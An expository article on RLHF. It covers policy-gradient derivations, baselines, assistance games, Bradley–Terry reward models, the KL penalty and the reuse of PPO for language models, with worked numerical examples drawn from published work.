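# Modularity of RLHF pipelines and the reuse of standard policy-gradient algorithms

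## Background: learned rewards, policy gradients and assistance games

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, today mostly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. It has two main stages. In the reward stage, people compare outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any output a single numerical score. In the policy stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system, called the policy, to produce outputs with high scores. The policy stage uses only these scores from the reward stage, so developers could use a general-purpose algorithm for it. For several years they usually chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 method also used to train agents to play the video game Dota 2.

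The assistance game is a slightly older approach to the same problem. A person and an AI assistant act together, but only the person knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it while already helping. A single policy does both, and there is no obvious way to divide the work. Researchers have mostly solved assistance games with purpose-built planners, and until recently could solve only very small ones. RLHF, meanwhile, was used to train ChatGPT. The difference may be due to RLHF's modularity, which assistance games lack. Assessing this explanation requires some background in reinforcement learning.

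### States, actions and rewards

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F.

- The **state** is the room's current temperature, say 65°F.
- The **action** is to switch the heater on or off.
- The **reward** is a number that arrives after each step: 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, 0 if not.
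- The **policy** is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action.
- The **return** is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode. If the thermostat acts six times in an hour and the room is in range on four of them, the return is 4.

Physics determines how fast the room warms up, and the policy cannot control it. At the start of training, the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many sampled episodes, or rollouts, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward, aiming for the policy with the highest expected return.

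RLHF for language models simplifies this picture. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reward is one score from the reward model at the end. Heating the room changes the thermostat's next state, but in the standard RLHF setup the response does not determine the next prompt, so each episode is one prompt and one response. The policy also starts out as a capable pretrained model, whereas the thermostat starts out flipping a switch at random. Lambert concludes that RLHF draws heavily on reinforcement learning but is implemented very differently from traditional reinforcement learning. This matters for modularity, since a standard algorithm might do well in RLHF partly because the episodes are short and the policy is already capable.

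### The policy gradient

Suppose the policy is a neural network with weights w, and write π(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. A rollout τ has probability p(τ) and return R(τ). The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

J(w) = E[R(τ)] = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. Differentiating the sum directly gives Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ). Nobody can enumerate every rollout, and this expression is not an average over the policy's own rollouts, so sampling cannot estimate it either. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard repair, which rests on a rule from calculus: ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting it turns the sum back into an average:

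∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The probability of a rollout is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the chance of each transition, and the policy's probability for each action. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on w. The rest have zero gradient and drop out:

∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

This is the basic policy gradient. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1988 and 1992, estimates it from sampled rollouts. For each rollout, the algorithm finds the change of weights that would make the rollout's actions more likely and multiplies that change by the return. It then averages the results and takes a step in that direction.

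Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a more general version in 1999, the policy-gradient theorem:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is a weight for how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. The formula has no term with the gradient of d(s), even though changing the policy also changes which states come up. The absence of this term makes the formula practical to estimate by sampling.

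In all these expressions, the reward is only a number that multiplies another term, and no step differentiates it. RLHF's modularity, so far as it has a mathematical basis, rests on this property. The same code runs whether the reward comes from a thermometer, a game's score counter, a network fitted to human comparisons or a program that checks an answer.

### Why a baseline helps

The policy-gradient estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy currently picks between two responses to a prompt with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 11 and 10. A single weight w controls the choice, giving the first response probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. A sample of the first gives a gradient estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of the second gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The true gradient is their average,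 0.25. Each sample misses by 5.25, which is 21 times the true gradient, so it would take 21² = 441 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient.

Subtracting the average reward, 10.5, from each reward before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first response and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for the second. Each sample now gives the exact gradient. In real problems the samples are never all exact, but subtracting the average generally brings them closer to the true gradient.

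The number subtracted is a baseline. It leaves the expected gradient alone because, for any b(s) that does not depend on the action,

E[b(s) ∇log π(a | s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

An algorithm can subtract any function of the state from the return without biasing the gradient estimate, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The usual choice, according to OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, is the average return the policy gets from that state. The difference estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the policy normally does from that state, so an action that does exactly as well as expected produces no update.

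The expected return from a state has to be estimated, so many algorithms, including PPO, train a second network, called a value network or critic, to predict it. Sutton and colleagues thought a learned value function was nearly indispensable, observing that REINFORCE, which doesn't use one, learned much more slowly and had attracted little attention. Language-model training later put that judgement in doubt, because a developer can sample several responses to the same prompt and use their average score as the baseline. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so that one batch of rollouts can be used for several updates.

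### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe that most later work starts from, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. Before the two main stages, the model is fine-tuned to imitate example answers (around ten thousand in Lambert's summary of the recipe). Developers then train a reward model on human preferences between responses, so that it gives the preferred response a higher score. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this stage. Finally, PPO trains the fine-tuned model to score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

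Lambert describes the last step of RLHF as using "an RL optimizer of choice", which shows how interchangeable practitioners consider the optimizer. RLHF is now one component of a longer training process. Developers also run reinforcement learning against verifiers, programs that score a response by checking it. This effectively keeps the policy stage and replaces the source of the rewards.

### Assistance games

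Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its formal definition, under the name in their title (CIRL for short). It is a game between two players, a human H and an assistant R, and it consists of:

- a set of world states S, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions;
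- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, which encode what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the same for both players;
- a starting distribution over pairs of state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

An assistance game starts with a randomly drawn state and reward parameter θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know its prior distribution. At each step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The assistant cannot determine this reward from what it observes, because the reward depends on θ.

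The human's policy can use θ, while the assistant's can use only the history. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the assistant's policy as πᴿ(aₜᴿ | hₜ), where hₜ contains every state and both players' actions up to the present. The assistant needs the whole history because any earlier action by the human may be evidence about θ. Both players aim to maximize the expected discounted sum of the shared reward.

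Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a toy example of this setup in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot starts out thinking every θ equally likely and sees two paperclips, it will reasonably guess that θ is well above a half and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on the first move and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The human's best move is therefore partly a way to inform the robot, even though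 the objective includes no term for teaching.

### Hidden information and POMDPs

The thermostat could observe everything relevant to its decision, but many agents can't. The standard model for them is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden and the agent gets only incomplete observations. The agent can't rely on the latest observation alone, because earlier ones may contain information about the hidden part. A good agent keeps a running estimate of what the hidden part is likely to be, and sometimes takes an action mainly for the information it brings.

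An assistance game becomes a POMDP once the human's policy is fixed, with the assistant as the only agent, the human as part of the environment, and θ as the hidden part of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that finding the best pair of policies, when neither is fixed, also reduces to a POMDP, and that in some optimal pair the assistant's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θ, which helps explain why these games are hard to solve.

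Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can still run on an assistance game. Each step of the derivation above holds when the history replaces the state in π(a | s), because the hidden parts of the problem do not depend on the policy's weights either. Whether PPO learns anything useful in an assistance game is an empirical question.

### Separate or together

Shah and colleagues contrasted reward learning with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Reward learning, which includes RLHF, is designed as two separate processes. One infers a reward function from human feedback, and the other finds a policy that does well on it. In assistance, a single policy both infers the reward and acts on it, as the situation requires.

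A thermostat for a household whose preferred temperature nobody has written down could be built using either RLHF or assistance. With RLHF, developers ask people to compare records of heated rooms, fit a reward model to the answers and train the controller against it. Once installed, the controller holds the room at whatever temperature the reward model favoured, and its training gave it no incentive to learn more about what the household prefers. The assistance version treats the preferred temperature as an unknown parameter, θ, and treats someone putting on a jumper as evidence about it. The controller might even let the room drift by a degree to see whether anybody reaches for the dial, provided the information is worth the discomfort. It can make that trade-off only if the same policy handles both the learning and the heating.

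The stages can be separate and still run at the same time. In the 2017 Atari experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues, from which modern RLHF descends, the reward predictor kept training while the agent learned to maximise its predictions. Training the predictor and training the agent were still two learning problems, each with its own objective.

This separation would plausibly help an engineer, who can work on one problem at a time and use an existing tool for the second. But other differences between RLHF and assistance games could explain just as well why RLHF was easier to build. A language model in RLHF usually gives one response, while an assistant takes a long series of actions under uncertainty. Training for an assistance game also requires a human model, which predicts how a person will react to the assistant's actions, and the policy stage of RLHF does not. The separation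 may also have drawbacks, since a policy trained on a finished reward model inherits that model's mistakes and, as Laidlaw and colleagues argue, has little incentive to ask what the user meant. It is an open question how much the separation itself made RLHF easier to build, and how serious its drawbacks are.

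## How a learned reward function links the two stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed in Atari games and simulated robot tasks that standard policy-gradient algorithms can learn from rewards predicted by a deep neural network fitted to people's judgements. Two years later, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. They included the penalty in the reward, so the policy stage still received a single number.

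### Three processes

The 2017 system has two neural networks, a policy that chooses actions and a reward predictor, r̂, that estimates the reward for each observation and action. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy plays the game or controls the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's rollouts. A person marks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
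3. Supervised learning fits r̂ to the comparisons collected so far.

Policy training, the collection of human comparisons, and the training of the learned reward function r̂ run asynchronously. Rollouts go to people who compare clips of them, the comparisons go to the training of r̂, and the latest weights of r̂ go to the training of the policy. The comparisons are used only to train r̂, and that training doesn't involve the policy's weights.

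The reward predictor was built partly to save money. Agents like these need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would be prohibitively expensive. With r̂ supplying the rewards, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour, assuming five hours' work at the US minimum wage. This saving doesn't depend on which algorithm trains the policy, so a reward predictor would have been worth building even if the policy stage had needed a purpose-built algorithm. The reuse of standard algorithms therefore can't fully explain the system's success.

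### From comparisons to scores

People supply comparisons, but the policy stage needs numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over two clips. The model assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Training looks for the r̂ that minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the actual answers:

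loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. The system discards pairs of clips that the person couldn't compare.

Suppose two clips have scores s₁ = 1.2 and s₂ = 0.2. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first, P(1 ≻ 2), is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The comparison adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss if the person prefers the first clip, and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if they prefer the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap s₁ − s₂ is P(1 ≻ 2) − μ₁, where μ₁ is 1 if the person prefers the first clip and 0 if they prefer the second. Gradient descent therefore widens the gap when the person prefers the first clip, since the derivative is −0.27, and narrows it more strongly when they give the less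 expected answer, since the derivative is then 0.73.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, because the formula depends only on the gap, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. The spread of the rewards also matters, since larger differences produce larger policy-gradient updates. A reward model that ranks every clip correctly can still cause problems if its numbers are too large or too small for the algorithm's settings. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed standard deviation, 0.05 on Atari, which let them keep the settings that already worked with the games' real scores. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the same value in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and warned that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

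The 2017 system also averaged several reward predictors and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. Neither change required modifying the algorithm that trained the policy.

### Choosing the reinforcement learning algorithm

Once r̂ has computed the rewards, Christiano and colleagues wrote, "we are left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem", which any algorithm suited to the domain can solve. Because r̂ keeps changing while the policy trains, they preferred methods that can handle a changing reward, such as policy-gradient methods, which had already succeeded on problems of this kind. These methods typically learn from fresh rollouts and then discard them, so the policy doesn't keep training on scores from an outdated r̂.

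"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method with a value network, for Atari games. For robot tasks it used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, which also limits how far each update can move the policy. Both algorithms ran with settings known to work on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. This was adjusted because TRPO normally relies on its limit on updates to keep the policy exploring, which may not be enough when the reward is changing. Adjusting only one setting across fifteen benchmark tasks is good evidence that the policy stage could reuse existing tools.

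Later work showed that the policy stage didn't have to use policy gradients. Ibarz and colleagues switched to DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and learns from stored past experience. They stored this experience without rewards, which the current reward model computed each time the algorithm reused it. They reported comparable success overall, though scores on individual games differed considerably from the 2017 results. *PEBBLE* (2021) describes a similar method for robot tasks, which relabels all past experience each time the reward model changes. Both changes are small, but they would be unnecessary if the reward function were fixed.

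OpenAI also released the reward predictor as open-source software. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes it as something developers can plug into any agent. The package came with three ready-made algorithms, including PPO.

### Results against the true reward

The benchmark tasks have built-in reward functions, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to grade it. For comparison, they ran reinforcement learning directly on the true reward. They also tried synthetic labels that always marked the clip with the higher true reward as the better one.

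On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although the learned reward made training less stable. Human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task. On one task with a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better, apparently because people were told to favour a robot that was standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that r̂ offered more guidance along the way because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward.

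Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human labels. Agents trained on human labels mostly did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or nearly matched the agent trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward, because an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and labellers rewarded any progress towards doing so. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout. Each human-label result comes from a single run, so small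 differences mean little.

The researchers then used the same settings as in the earlier experiments to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

These experiments show that a standard algorithm can learn from a learned reward, at least when people keep supplying comparisons during training. Agents did poorly when all the comparisons were collected at the start. The experiments measured performance against agents trained on the true reward. They didn't include a system that learned the goal and the behaviour jointly, so the results can't show how much harder that would have been.

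### A restricted assistance game

Christiano and colleagues related their method to assistance games, describing it as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human can interact only by stating preferences.

In the 2017 system, the human only compares clips, unlike the human in the paperclip game. This restriction removes much of the difficulty because the Bradley–Terry formula is the only human model the developers need.

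The policy maximises the current reward estimate r̂ and ignores uncertainty about the goal. A separate procedure decides what to ask people by choosing the pairs of clips on which the reward predictors averaged to give r̂ disagree most. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Keeping uncertainty out of the policy stage made that stage a problem that A2C and TRPO could already solve.

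Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) defended this trade-off in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. One advantage they listed was that developers could plug in a more capable agent as reinforcement learning improved. They considered an optimal solution to CIRL unrealistic because it prescribes the user's behavior, which designers can't control. They were predicting which approach should be easier, before anyone had tried both on a large problem.

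### Putting the KL penalty inside the reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The researchers trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four responses, so the denominator of the Bradley–Terry formula had four terms instead of two. The reward model r gave each whole response y to a prompt x a single score.

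GPT-2 could already write fairly fluently, and training on r alone can destroy that ability. Without any penalty, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment wrote phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy, using PPO, on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here π is the policy, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

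Suppose the reward model gives a response a score of 1.2, and the policy is now about 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The log-ratio is about 3, so with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the reward falls to 1.2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.9. PPO uses only the 0.9, regardless of which part came from human judgements.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it also defines part of the goal, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

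In some experiments, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" automatically adjusted β, the weight on the KL penalty, to reach a chosen KL divergence from the original model. At each step, β rose by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and fell by up to 2% if it was below. Labellers preferred continuations from a model trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

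The modified reward has an odd feature. Ordinary rewards don't depend on the policy's weights, but R contains π, so a full derivative has an extra term:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R]

Only the penalty in R depends on the weights, so ∇R = −β ∇log π. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, which is also why an algorithm can subtract a baseline. The ∇R term therefore averages to zero, and the algorithm can treat R as a constant and still get the right gradient.

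This result depends on where the penalty is added. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four common ways of including it, and only putting the log-ratio in the reward gave an unbiased gradient. If developers add the log-ratio to the loss and differentiate it directly, its gradient is zero on average, so the penalty contributes only noise. GRPO, a later policy-gradient method, puts a different estimate of the KL divergence in the loss. In the paper's experiments, this approach trained stably but gave worse results.

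They tested this on mathematics problems, with a verifier supplying the reward. At β = 0.05, replacing GRPO's version with the log-ratio in the reward improved one 7-billion-parameter model's scores by about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. For a second model, the gains were about 16% and 4%. The proof that the gradient is unbiased requires fresh rollouts from the current policy, but the log-ratio in the reward also outperformed GRPO's version when the rollouts were somewhat out of date.

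The KL-penalised objective is still the typical form for RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook.

### The optimal policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues give as

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into R:

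R(x, y) = β log Z(x) − β log(π(y | x) / π*(y | x))

The penalised reward, averaged over the policy's responses to x, is β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so π* is optimal. Under π*, every response to a prompt has the same penalised reward, β log Z(x), so no response has an advantage over any other and the expected update is zero.

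Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference model finds equally likely, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the first with probability 0.73, which is also the share of people who would prefer it under the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.1, the first response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second. The policy almost never produces the second response, although 27% of people would prefer it.

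Computing π* directly is infeasible for a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the formula depends only on the reward, the reference model and β, so the target is the same for any algorithm used in the policy stage. Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check PPO on an artificial sentiment reward. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them, which is practical only when the policy stays fairly close to that model. PPO was well short of the optimum after 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, but more training closed most of the gap.

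The formula also made it possible to bypass the policy stage. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a method that rewrites the objective so that developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, using a classifier-like loss. DPO needs neither an explicit reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Why the networks stayed separate

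Ziegler and colleagues started the reward model and the policy from the same language model but trained them as separate networks. They had hoped to use one network for both jobs because it would save computation. Training on the policy's task might also have improved the reward model and kept it strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it.

Several attempts to use one network for both the reward model and the policy failed, which the researchers blamed on the imbalance in the data. They had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model, but 2 million episodes for the policy. Giving the two tasks equal numbers of examples would have meant repeating the labels about 33 times, and the reward model overfits when labels are repeated too often. For this reason, the separate reward model was trained on each label only once. Ibarz and colleagues had also tried sharing weights on Atari,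 without a significant improvement. Separate networks were therefore partly a fallback, since at least one of these teams would have preferred to combine them.

By 2025, Lu and colleagues had trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to serve as both policy and reward model. It writes several responses to a prompt and scores them, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. To keep the scoring tied to outside judgements, the same training run includes sets of responses with a known ranking, and the model receives a higher reward the closer its ranking is to the known one. The model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, against 42.2 for a version with a separate reward model. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, it scored 85.2 against 83.6.

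This comparison comes from one team and covers one model size, but it weakens the case that reusing a standard algorithm requires two separate networks. Lu and colleagues turned judging responses into another task with a numerical reward, which let them train both abilities with GRPO in a single loop.

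## Using PPO from an existing library on language models

PPO comes from work on simulated robots and video games, in which an agent takes many actions and may receive a reward after any of them. A language model in RLHF writes one response and receives one score. Ziegler and colleagues still trained GPT-2 with PPO2, the version of the algorithm in OpenAI's Baselines library, and kept most of its default settings. How far this counts as reuse depends on what PPO consists of and how much work it took to fit text generation to it. Two reproductions of OpenAI's experiments, from 2023 and 2024, documented that work in detail.

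### Several updates from one batch

Because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, PPO uses each batch for several updates. The basic policy gradient doesn't justify this, since after the first update the batch no longer comes from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated policy-gradient updates on the same rollouts often damaged the policy.

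PPO stores the probabilities from the policy that generated the batch, π_old, and compares them with the current ones:

ratioₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Multiplying each advantage Aₜ by this ratio corrects for the outdated sampling, so an action that the current policy would choose twice as often counts twice as much. At the start of each batch the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of E[ratioₜ Aₜ] equals the policy gradient. The correction becomes less reliable as the policies move apart, partly because it ignores changes in which states the policy visits. But maximising E[ratioₜ Aₜ] without restraint would drive them apart, because the objective keeps rising as actions with positive advantages become more likely.

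TRPO prevents this with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which makes the algorithm fairly complicated. PPO uses a clipped objective instead:

L(w) = E[min(ratioₜ Aₜ, clip(ratioₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ)]

The clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice, and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10. If the action's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12, and beyond that the action contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops improving the objective at 0.08.

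The minimum in the formula matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If a good action's probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, the clipped term is constant at 0.8Aₜ and has no gradient, so clipping alone would not correct the mistake. The minimum is the unclipped term, 0.5Aₜ, whose gradient pushes the probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random. These policies had two hidden layers of 64 units, or a few thousand weights, so the results were weak evidence of how the objective would perform on a language model with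 hundreds of millions.

Clipping discourages large changes relative to π_old, which PPO replaces after every batch, while the KL penalty in the reward discourages drift from the reference model, which stays fixed during the policy stage. A policy could therefore stay inside the clipping range in every batch and still end up far from the reference model.

### Estimating the advantage

The clipped objective needs an advantage for every action. PPO gets it from the value network, V(s), which it trains to minimise the squared error of the predicted returns. After each action, the algorithm can check whether things went better than predicted:

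δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the reward just received, plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the earlier prediction. A single δ misses any consequence that the value network hasn't learned to foresee. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) presented in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, therefore adds later ones with shrinking weights:

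Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value network. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the estimate has little noise, but errors in V bias it. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(sₜ). Errors in V then can't bias the estimate, but every later action adds noise to it. Bias is more dangerous than noise because more data averages out noise but not bias. Compared with λ = 1, PPO2's default of 0.95 adds a little bias and reduces noise.

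Each PPO iteration collects a batch with the current policy, computes the advantages, takes several gradient steps on the clipped objective and the value network's error, and then discards the batch.

### Tokens as actions

So far we have treated a whole response as one action. For PPO, Ziegler and colleagues' code splits the response into tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state.

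The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. This makes it possible to charge the KL penalty token by token without changing the total. Each token yₜ receives the reward

rₜ = −β log(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

and the last token also receives the reward model's score, r(x, y).

Clipping also applies to each token separately, and here the choice matters. The style tasks used continuations of 24 tokens. If each token becomes 5% more likely, its ratio is 1.05, well below the limit of 1.2, but the whole continuation becomes 1.05²⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as likely. Clipping the ratio for the whole continuation at 1.2 would have removed the incentive for further increases after a change of less than 1% per token.

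Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post by Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, has a small example. The prompt is the single token "usually" and the response consists of a comma, "he" and "would". The reward model gives the response 0.4, and β is 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks. After an update, the log-probabilities might look like this:

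| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | −0.15 × log-ratio | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 | | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 | | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | −0.095 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The post omits the minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model. The table subtracts the penalty, as in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. The rewards add up to 0.361, which is 0.4 minus 0.15 times the summed log-ratio of 0.261. The penalty is positive on average but can be negative for individual tokens. Here, the first two tokens get small bonuses because the policy has become less likely than the reference model to write them.

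If the value network predicts 0 everywhere, then with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 the advantages of the three tokens are 0.331, 0.296 and 0.305. PPO would therefore make all three tokens more likely, even though the score arrived only at the end. If the value network had predicted 0.3 before each token, the advantages would be 0.060, 0.011 and 0.005. Because the response did only slightly better than expected, it should change the policy very little.

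PPO2's default discount is 0.99, which suits games where early points are worth more than late ones. In a 75-token summary, the longest that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, this would shrink the final score to 48% of its size at the first token. They set the discount to 1. A discount of 0, which would credit each token only with its own reward, would ruin training. A comment on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* points out that the policy would then match the original model until the last token, which would get credit for the entire score.

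However, they left λ at its default, and λ has a similar effect. With λ = 0.95, a prediction error at the end of a 75-token summary is scaled down to about 2% of its size in the first token's advantage. The value network has to make up the difference by predicting the score from an unfinished summary, so PPO's estimate of each token's contribution depends on how accurate those predictions are. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe a trained value network as effectively a reward model for every token.

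### Settings that stayed the same

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, the successor to the 2019 experiments. Apart from the learning rate, their PPO settings closely follow OpenAI's. One can therefore trace the Baselines defaults listed in *ppo2.py* through to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

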